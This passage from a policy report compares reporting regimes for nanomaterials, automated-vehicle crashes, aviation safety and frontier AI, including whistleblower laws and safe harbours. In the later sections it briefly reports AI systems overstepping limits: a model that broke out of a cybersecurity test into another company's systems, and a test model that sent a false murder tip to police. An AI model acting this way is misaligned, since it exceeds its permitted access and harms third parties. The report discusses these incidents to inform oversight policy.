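Another possible explanation is that firms did not understand what the authorities wanted. Defra seems to have believed this about its own scheme. In December 2007 it was rewriting its guidance to clarify the scheme's purpose and planned to publish it in February, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*. By May it had received no new submissions, and in its next report it still recommended stating the objectives and data requirements more clearly (Technology Law Source's *DEFRA Voluntary Reporting* (2008)). Two more submissions came before the scheme closed, so if confusion was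 a large part of the problem, Defra's attempts to clear it up made little difference.

Firms may also have failed to report because they did not know they were handling nanomaterials. This is plausible for a paint maker that buys its pigment, but much less so for the pigment supplier. It also cannot explain why most of the companies that EPA approached by letter, by phone or in person did not take part. Even if every participant came from EPA's list of more than 160 companies and associations, fewer than one in five of those approached took part.

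### France requires an answer

Since 2013, anyone in France who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams a year of a nanoscale substance has had to declare the substance's identity, quantity and uses annually. ANSES, the national agency for food, environmental and occupational health, manages the register, called R-Nano.

More than 930 organisations, about 670 of them French, had filed 3,409 declarations by the end of June 2013, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules*. The declarations covered 500,000 tonnes of material put on the French market in 2012. The National Law Review reports that the number of declarations rose to 10,417 in 2014 and 14,584 in 2015.

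The number of French declarations overstates the contrast with Britain, because each distributor of a substance files its own declaration and one material can be counted many times. Defra's voluntary scheme also asked for toxicology data, which the French form does not require. Still, 670 French organisations reported in the first year, while British industry made nine submissions in two years, and the two economies are similar in size. The legal duty to report must account for much of that difference.

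The rapid growth after 2013 is also some evidence that firms did not know what they were handling, because many apparently took a year or two to discover that the law applied to them. The French system helps by having each supplier give its customers the number of its own declaration, which they can quote instead of describing a substance they know little about. This can be slow, and in 2025 the ministry extended the deadline by a month, mainly for distributors at the end of the supply chain who receive these numbers late.

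### A compulsory rule that few firms answered

The American experience makes the case for compulsory reporting less clear. In January 2017 EPA issued a rule requiring companies to report nanoscale forms of chemicals already on the market. EPA (2017) presented the rule as a way to fill some of the gaps left by the voluntary programme. Firms that had made or processed such a material in the previous three years had one year to file a single report, and firms planning to make or process a new one had to report it beforehand.

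In 2020 EPA expected 285 reports a year, according to its paperwork estimate, *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*. When EPA next revised the estimate, it had received 27 reports in three years, about 3% of the number forecast. Only 37 manufacturers and processors had reported since 2017. Total notifications had reached 90 by May 2025, according to *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

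| Scheme | Duty to report | Who responded | What they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2006–2008 | None | Companies and academics | 11 submissions |
| US voluntary programme, to December 2008 | None | 29 companies and associations | Information on 123 materials |
| France, first year | Every year, above 100 grams | More than 930 organisations | 3,409 declarations |
| US rule of 2017 | Once per material | 37 companies by 2024 | 90 notifications by May 2025 |

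The compulsory American rule produced fewer notifications than the number of materials volunteers had reported in less than a year, partly because the rule covered less. Many of the volunteers' materials existed only for research. The rule also exempts some small firms, materials without "unique or novel" properties, and materials that EPA had already reviewed as new chemicals. But EPA knew about these exemptions when it made its forecast, so they do not explain why the forecast was so wrong.

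Unclear definitions are a better explanation here than they were for the voluntary schemes. A company had to work out whether it had a "discrete form" of a chemical, which depended on a complex set of factors. Industry groups asked EPA to keep the rule on hold until six months after the agency published guidance (*Request for Continued Stay of Nanoscale Materials Reporting Rule* (2017)). EPA instead issued the final guidance on the day the rule took effect. A law firm wrote in *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule* that whether a company had to report was "still not straightforward".

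Some firms may also have ignored the rule, and few materials may have qualified. The number of reports alone is not enough to determine how much each explanation contributed. EPA responded by cutting its next forecast to 16 firms in total, based partly on how many reports it had received. That is sensible for estimating paperwork, but such a forecast will look accurate even if most firms are breaking the law. Repeating the 2008 comparison with product databases would be a better test of compliance.

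### Amounts and uses are not hazards

France's register shows which nanomaterials are in the country, in what quantities and for what purposes, but not whether they are dangerous. The law lets the authorities ask any declarant for data on toxicity and exposure, but they had never done so by January 2026, according to the official report on the register, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l'état nanoparticulaire* (2026). After thirteen rounds of declarations, the authorities share the blame with companies for the missing hazard data.

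The information that firms did file was often poor. ANSES's *Nanomaterials* (2020) reviewed 52,000 declarations from 2013 to 2017 and found that 90% of the data on characteristics such as particle size and surface area were unusable. Only 10% of declarations gave correct information on use. ANSES blamed the flexibility the scheme had given firms at the start to make filing easier, such as letting them answer some questions with "information unavailable". Since customers reuse their suppliers' declarations, one bad entry can spread down a supply chain.

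Since 2022, firms at the top of the supply chain have no longer been able to answer "information unavailable" to certain questions on the form. The 2026 report says it will take several years of declarations to judge whether this has improved the data. ANSES had also suggested a system for checking what firms file. Inspectors do look at some declarations. In one case recorded on Géorisques, the government's risk website, they asked an ink company for documents to support its declaration.

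Public access to the French register is also limited. Much of it is automatically confidential, including quantities, trade names, customers and nearly everything about a substance's identity except its chemical name, whereas in the American system a company has to claim confidentiality. The public gets chemical names, uses and combined tonnages. Public bodies on a short list can request more and had done so at least 28 times by January 2026, for instance to study construction workers' exposure to titanium dioxide. ANSES wants more health bodies added to that list and a review of the confidentiality rules.

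The register is most useful for showing where to investigate. ANSES examined declarations that mentioned pesticides, wrote to the main sellers and learned that the nanomaterials were almost always secondary ingredients. It then commissioned a study. Following up can be harder when it depends on volunteers. Santé publique France, the public health agency, tried to monitor the health of people who work with nanomaterials through its EpiNano programme. It ended the programme after struggling to recruit workplaces, partly because no regulation required or encouraged them to take part. Although the register records 300,000 to 400,000 tonnes of nanomaterials a year, the number of exposed workers is still unknown, according to the agency's *Report on the EpiNano National Program*.

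The 2017 American rule asks for health and safety data, but only what a company already has or can reasonably obtain. REACH goes further and has required specific information on nanoscale forms since 2020, but its one-tonne threshold is 10,000 times the French one. According to the OECD document, German authorities reviewed these requirements after five years and found the data still insufficient. Some of the necessary test methods did not exist or did not yet work for nanomaterials, and a company further down the supply chain that turned an ordinary substance into a nanoscale one did not have to register it.

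EPA has received almost 300 notices about nanomaterials since 2005 through its ordinary review of new chemicals, far more than through the 2017 rule. Here too, EPA often lacks the data to assess the materials, so it permits them with conditions. It may require protective equipment for workers, forbid releases into rivers and lakes, and allow only the uses named in the notice. Because of confidentiality claims, EPA sometimes cannot tell the public that the chemical it is restricting is a nanomaterial.

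## Automated vehicles: compulsory crash reports and the Cruise case

The 2017 rule on nanomaterials left each firm to work out whether it had to report. For automated vehicles, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, named the companies that must report crashes. It issued its Standing General Order in June 2021, and the list now includes 106 manufacturers and operators. Before the order, the timely information NHTSA received about these crashes was limited and varied between manufacturers, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

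The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the system handed back control at the last moment.

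| System in use | What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Either | Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days |
| Automated driving | A vehicle needed towing | Five days |
| Automated driving | Property damage above $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | 15th of the next month |

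The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. Unlike DuPont under section 8(e), the company does not decide whether the evidence is serious enough to report.

Companies fill in an online form and may claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation system, the crash narrative, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed for). A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139m for a related series of violations.

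These are the terms of NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. Earlier versions required a report of the most serious crashes within one day and a second report after ten days. The amendment also added the $1,000 threshold, stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes just because a vehicle needed towing, and ended most duplicate reports.

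NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged, and it plans to make it a permanent regulation. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will file about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports and 5,400 automated-driving reports a year, each taking roughly two hours' work. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden. Such reports would be valuable, but it would be hard to define a near miss without the agency receiving too many reports of hard braking.

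The reports do lead to action. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer, after 16 reported crashes in Dallas and Austin. By August Avride had recalled 223 vehicles to correct software that could make them change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

### What Cruise left out

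Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

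Cruise told journalists that the other driver was to blame and that its car had braked hard. It showed them a video that ended at the impact. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise still did not correct what it had told the press.

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video at the meetings on 3 October and rely on it to show what had happened. They did not mention the dragging aloud, and in some meetings the internet connection was so poor that officials may not have seen it.

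| Regulator | What Cruise provided | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video meeting, then one-day and ten-day reports that left out the dragging | $1.5m civil penalty |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | A video meeting on 3 October, and a full copy of the video ten days later | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging, and the full video on 19 October | $112,500 penalty |

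According to its suspension order, the Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another government agency. It then asked Cruise for the full video, and suspended the permits on 24 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the department the full video on 3 October. Both may have been telling the truth, because the connection was bad when Cruise showed the video.

Quinn Emanuel published its findings in January 2024, after reviewing more than 200,000 documents and interviewing 88 people. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. The firm had some reason to be gentle because the companies it was investigating were paying it, although its report was critical. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting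 a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with the more charitable parts of Quinn Emanuel's report.

The three penalties came to about $2.1m. NHTSA's penalty was roughly 1% of the maximum in the current order. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. The company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though GM also cited cost and growing competition. EPA had no comparable power over DuPont, which could go on making Teflon while the two argued about reports.

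Cruise filed its first report to NHTSA on time, so a regulator checking only whether companies had filed would have counted it as a success. NHTSA says it compares reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. This is a good way to find unreported crashes, but it works less well for finding facts missing from a report, especially when the company has the only clear recording.

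Short deadlines cause some honest gaps. NHTSA accepts that a first report may be incomplete, and a company must update it on learning something new but need not investigate further. Cruise did not have this excuse, because it knew about the dragging before it filed. Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted independent verification of the reports, but NHTSA refused because verification would delay the information and add to the burden. A less burdensome improvement would be to ask specifically what the vehicle did after the impact. A company can call an omission from a free-text narrative an oversight, but a false answer to a direct question is much harder to explain away. Any law on AI incidents that relies on the developer's own account would benefit from direct questions for the same reason.

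### Counts without miles

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far they drive, so the public cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports. The reports are also hard to interpret because companies differ in what share of their crashes they hear about.

Suppose two companies sell driver-assistance systems, and each system is involved in 50 serious crashes in a year. Company A's cars automatically transmit data after a crash, so the company learns of all 50. Company B relies on owners to report crashes and learns of ten.

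| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that happened | 50 | 50 |
| Crashes reported | 50 | 10 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 25 million | 10 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 2 | 1 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |

A looks five times as dangerous as B by raw crash count and twice as dangerous per mile, but B's true rate is two and a half times A's. A fair comparison requires mileage data, but that is enough only if both companies detect crashes equally well.

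NHTSA warns readers of its data about both problems. Companies have trouble detecting crashes mainly with Level 2 systems, because private owners drive the cars and many models record little data. Robotaxis carry many sensors, and their operators usually know about a crash at once.

Outsiders have tried to estimate crash rates themselves. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin reported 14 crashes in about its first eight months. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that this was one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate for human drivers. The estimate is based on roughly 800,000 paid miles, so the crash rate would be lower if the cars had also driven many miles without passengers.

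Which crashes are counted also matters, because the order requires reports of minor bumps that a human driver might never mention to the police. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers, reviewed reports on highly automated vehicles from several companies and judged only 22% of the crashes serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14, there would be about three such crashes. That would be one every 260,000 miles, but three crashes are too few to support a conclusion either way.

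NHTSA says it does not collect mileage because the order is an early-warning system and "not currently a program designed to support normalized" comparisons. It can ask for mileage when it investigates, and its settlement with Cruise required regular figures on the company's fleet and miles driven. Leaving mileage out of the crash reports is reasonable for finding defects, since a single crash can reveal a fault. But robotaxi operators know their mileage, and reporting it once a month would take very little effort. Avride, for example, responded to an investigation by saying that its crashes per mile were falling, and without mileage reports the public has to take its word for it.

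### Tesla's redactions

The narrative is the most informative field on the form. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla has withheld from the public 99.9% of the narratives in its Level 2 reports, which cover nearly 4,000 crashes and make up about 85% of the industry's total. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Tesla's large share doesn't by itself indicate danger, because Tesla owners probably drive more miles with Level 2 systems than anyone else, and its cars transmit a lot of data.

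NHTSA receives the full text, so the redactions mostly affect researchers, journalists, buyers and state governments. The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act for more of the data. According to The Drive, Tesla argued in court that rivals could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, causing the company "financial and economic harm". The Post's lawyers replied that drivers can already see the information on their dashboards, according to a summary on thenote.app.

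Tesla gave similar reasons for keeping other material secret. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because many of Tesla's crash reports had arrived months late. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to keep the company's answers to the audit secret permanently, arguing that they would help competitors improve their software and their methods of investigating incidents. It added that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear the brand.

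A rival could learn something from seeing which software version failed in which situation. The argument about efficacy is weaker as policy, because buyers need to know how well a safety system works. The law, however, mostly favours Tesla. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), a federal judge ruled that the narratives and version data were confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm. The judge also ruled that NHTSA had not shown such harm for the data on operational design domains.

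In May 2026 Tesla nevertheless released all 17 narratives for its robotaxis. Until then it had been the only operator of automated vehicles to redact its narratives completely. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them. Tesla had therefore spent months withholding information that was largely in its favour, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that information is damaging because a company withholds it.

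The narratives also revealed a hazard that the other fields had not. In two of the crashes, a remote operator had taken over a stuck car and driven it into a fence or a construction barricade at under 10 mph. Electrek (2026) later reported a third such crash, in Houston. Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can judge whether three crashes is a high number.

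Tesla's crash narratives for its Level 2 systems remained hidden. Lambert has been matching the redacted reports to local news of fatal accidents, using the city, month, vehicle and time of the crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance on were stationary in live traffic lanes, for reasons Tesla redacted. Such matching can show that a system was on, but not whether it caused the crash.

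### Checking Waymo's figures

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its mileage, though the order does not require it, along with its own comparisons with human drivers. In September 2026 it said its rate of serious crashes was 95% lower than theirs, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

Outsiders can check much of this. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and its mileage from the company. They read the narratives to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, then compared the rate of those crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas and years. The rate for Waymo's driverless cars was 68% lower, and they ran into the back of another vehicle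 91% less often.

The 68% figure is consistent with Waymo's 95%, which covers only serious crashes. It may understate the difference between Waymo and human drivers, because human drivers fail to report some crashes that they should, while the researchers counted every Waymo crash that seemed reportable. The main weaknesses are that the researchers used their own judgment to sort the narratives and relied on Waymo for the mileage.

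The method works only if the narratives are public and detailed. In a July 2026 filing, Waymo used more than 200 words to describe a collision with an SUV, including which parts of the vehicles touched and in what order. Tesla used fewer than 40 to report a simpler event in September, when a robotaxi hit a pothole. Outsiders could not do the same study of Tesla's Level 2 crashes while those narratives are redacted. Teoh and colleagues consider sorting even Waymo's narratives by hand unsustainable as the number of crashes grows, and they want better national data on crashes and mileage.

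## Protection for people and companies that report problems

Before Cruise met its regulators, more than 100 of its employees knew that one of its robotaxis had dragged a woman. Any of them could have told an official, but might have lost their job for it. Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has allowed pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in American aviation to report hazards, including their own mistakes, with much less fear.

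The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. A United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake in October and survived, but United shared the lesson only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

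### Why pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA can fine them or suspend their licences. Within a year the FAA had handed responsibility for receiving reports to NASA, the space agency, which understands aviation but cannot punish pilots. The FAA still funds the system, but NASA pays for the director so that the system stays independent (NASA, 2017).

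The reporting form has a strip at the top for the sender's name and address. Two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They group reports of the same event and may phone the sender with questions. The staff then return the strip to the sender as proof of having reported. They remove all other identifying details and destroy the original report. The reports they select for full analysis go into a public database.

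When a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. In 2023, it passed on a report about a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the loop, so a controller could have expected an aircraft on one side of a navigation beacon while its crew flew on the other. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and said the charts should be corrected by October. An inspector looking for violations would probably have missed this hazard because no pilot had broken a rule.

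People who report get two kinds of protection. A federal regulation, quoted by NASA (2016), bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar. It can then record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
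- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. Britain, Canada, Brazil and other countries have set up similar systems.

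The reports cannot measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. Pilots have more reason to report a mistake if they suspect that a controller noticed it. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with statistics based only on the number of reports. For instance, reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is little evidence that flying became safer. A rise in reports can likewise result from more hazards, more flights or more trust in NASA.

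### What carries over to AI

Having an independent body receive reports and granting limited immunity would be as useful in AI as in aviation. Removing names would work less well, because only a few companies build frontier models (the most capable AI models at the time), while thousands of American pilots fly the same types of aircraft. Even without names, a report that a model had escaped from an unusual test could identify the company and perhaps the team. Destroying the original record would also be a mistake, because investigators may need a model's logs to work out why it misbehaved.

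A bigger difference between aviation and AI is who might punish the person reporting. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears the FAA, which can promise leniency, while an AI researcher who thinks their company is ignoring a danger mainly fears the company. NASA says its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is not a whistleblowing system. AI researchers need employment law to protect them from retaliation by their company.

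People and companies that reported problems had little protection in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo refused, although he risked losing nearly $2m in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

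In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected to broad confidentiality agreements that kept them from raising concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because these mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

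Companies need confidentiality agreements because a departing engineer may know how to reproduce a frontier model, and the letter accepted that trade secrets deserve protection. But a ban on criticism also covers opinions and public facts, and it is hard to see what legitimate interest requires a lifelong ban.

### Three legal answers

California and the European Union have begun to protect people who report dangers or violations in AI. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU AI Office, which supervises the most general AI models for the European Commission, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since August 2026. Members of Congress have proposed a U.S. federal law, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

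| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role with power to investigate or correct the problem |
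| EU law | People who learn of a breach through their work, including former staff, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities or the AI Office, and the public under certain conditions |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act |

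California's SB 53 limits its whistleblower protection to staff who work on the risks of critical safety incidents, which frontier developers must report under state law. This leaves out thousands of junior employees, freelancers and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Some of them are still protected by an older California law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 extends this law, which covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or a manager. A software engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting that a developer has broken SB 53, but may not be when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

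The remedies under SB 53 are also disputed. The attorney general can seek up to $1m per violation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says workers can sue for damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law does not provide compensatory or punitive damages and that its ambiguities will lead to long court cases.

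The EU tool lets people report anonymously in any official EU language. The AI Office can ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox, much as NASA's analysts phone pilots for details, and they can answer without giving a name. A company may still guess who sent a report if only a few people knew the facts in it. New York's attorney general also accepts anonymous complaints and in September 2026 urged AI workers to send them, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

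Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might break out of a cybersecurity test and get into another company's systems, as happened to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53 would protect the employee's warning only if they reasonably believed the danger could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage. EU law would protect it only if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act. Sayidali and colleagues favour the federal bill because it would let an employee report a substantial and specific danger without having to identify a breach of the law or predict a catastrophe.

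The bill covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employee who went to a regulator the day the danger was discovered, before the company could respond, might have no protection. It may be reasonable to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but if the danger is urgent, the employee should not have to guess how long to wait.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" has applied to federal employees for decades, though employers may object that it is vague and invites complaints from staff with a grudge. The bill protects only reports made to officials or within the company, which limits the harm from a mistaken report.

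### Proving retaliation

A company can nearly always give another reason for dismissing someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the federal bill, an employee would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The bill takes this test from an aviation whistleblower law. Employees who won would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

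The bill would not settle every case. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside organisation investigating the Hugging Face breach. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers deny that they went beyond their jobs. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. The public evidence is not enough to decide who is right. But even if Balesni's account is correct, the bill might not help him, because outside safety organisations are not on its list of recipients.

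The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee in May 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. In October three members of the House introduced a broader bill to protect whistleblowers at any workplace under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

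### A safe harbour for companies

Whistleblower laws protect people who report against their employer's wishes, but an authority would usually learn more, and sooner, if the company itself reported. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, alongside wider reporting duties. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

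Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report that helps other developers prevent the next incident can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case against the company. Companies want this protection for that reason, which is also why their lawyers discourage memos about hazards.

The main objection to immunity is that it can excuse negligence. A company that can avoid liability for an accident by reporting it has less reason to prevent it, and the victims may go without compensation.

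Suppose an AI incident would do $100m of harm, and the regulator would fine the company $20m. If the company reports the incident, the victims claim the full $100m. If it hides the incident, outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out, in which case the company pays both the damages and the fine. Beforehand, the company can spend $4m on a precaution that cuts the chance of the incident from 10% to 2%. The precaution is worth buying if it saves the company more than $4m.

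| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Does the company report? | Expected saving from the precaution | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $120m | $60m | No | $4.8m | Yes |
| Full immunity for reporting | $0 | $60m | Yes | $0 | No |
| No fine for reporting | $100m | $60m | No | $4.8m | Yes |
| No fine for reporting, $140m fine for hiding | $100m | $120m | Yes | $8m | Yes |

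Full immunity gets companies to report but removes their reason to take care, as critics fear. Waiving only the fine is not enough to get them to report, because the damages are larger than the fine. The combination that works is to waive the fine for companies that report, still require them to compensate victims, and severely punish companies that hide problems. This requires a legal duty to report as well as a safe harbour. The example assumes that the company can pay the damages and that a court can trace the harm to it, which is often uncertain in AI.

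Reports of near misses are easier to protect because there are no victims to compensate. Waiving the fine removes most of the immediate legal risk of reporting one. This is roughly what the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) offers pilots, and it is probably the best place to start with AI companies.

A company might still worry that a near-miss report will be used against it in a lawsuit over a later accident. The law could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them obtain the underlying logs and question the engineers. Similarly, plaintiffs suing for damages after a transport accident in the United States cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered. For AI, this protection should probably end if the company does not fix the fault, since an ignored warning is some of the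 best evidence of negligence.

The FAA has a separate programme for companies. It waives fines for an airline that reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. The airline gets no leniency if the violation suggests that the airline is unqualified to operate.

An AI safe harbour would also need a clear deadline. In July 2026 a model that the AI developer Anthropic was testing sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic might have met a ten-day deadline that ran from detection. Under the ASRS wording, which also counts from when the person should have known, it might have missed the deadline by two months. The ASRS wording is better for AI, because a deadline that runs only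 from detection rewards developers for monitoring their models badly. But the authority would have to say in advance what monitoring it expects. The terms of EPA's 1991 amnesty were unclear enough that DuPont could argue it was protected for information it had never reported.

IAPS also suggests a financial incentive that requires no immunity. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined a reporting scheme and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. They would therefore risk losing money if they stayed silent, which the firms that ignored the voluntary schemes for nanomaterials did not. However, a developer could avoid the deposit by not joining, and whoever ran the scheme would have to judge good faith without knowing what a developer had left out.

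## Government testing of AI models in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain now test frontier AI models before release, so they depend less on what companies choose to write in incident reports. In both countries, the testers rely on the developers' consent. The United States had first required developers by law to report, but that requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

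### Reports by law, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Anyone who wilfully withholds it risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

Developers of the largest models had to report to the Commerce Department on their current and planned training runs, their security and their safety tests. The security reports covered who held a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and how the developer protected them, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of very large clusters.

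The duty applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion word fragments would just cross the threshold. OpenAI probably used about a fifth of the threshold amount to train GPT-4, its best model at the time, so the order may not have covered any model then on sale. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower.

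A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross a computing threshold, without having to judge how dangerous the model is. DuPont's dispute with EPA over PFOA was about such a judgment. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount, so a fixed threshold eventually misses models as capable as the ones it was meant to catch. The order let the Commerce Department revise the threshold.

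The order also shared a weakness with the original TSCA. Developers had to report the results of any safety tests they ran, but the order did not require them to run tests.

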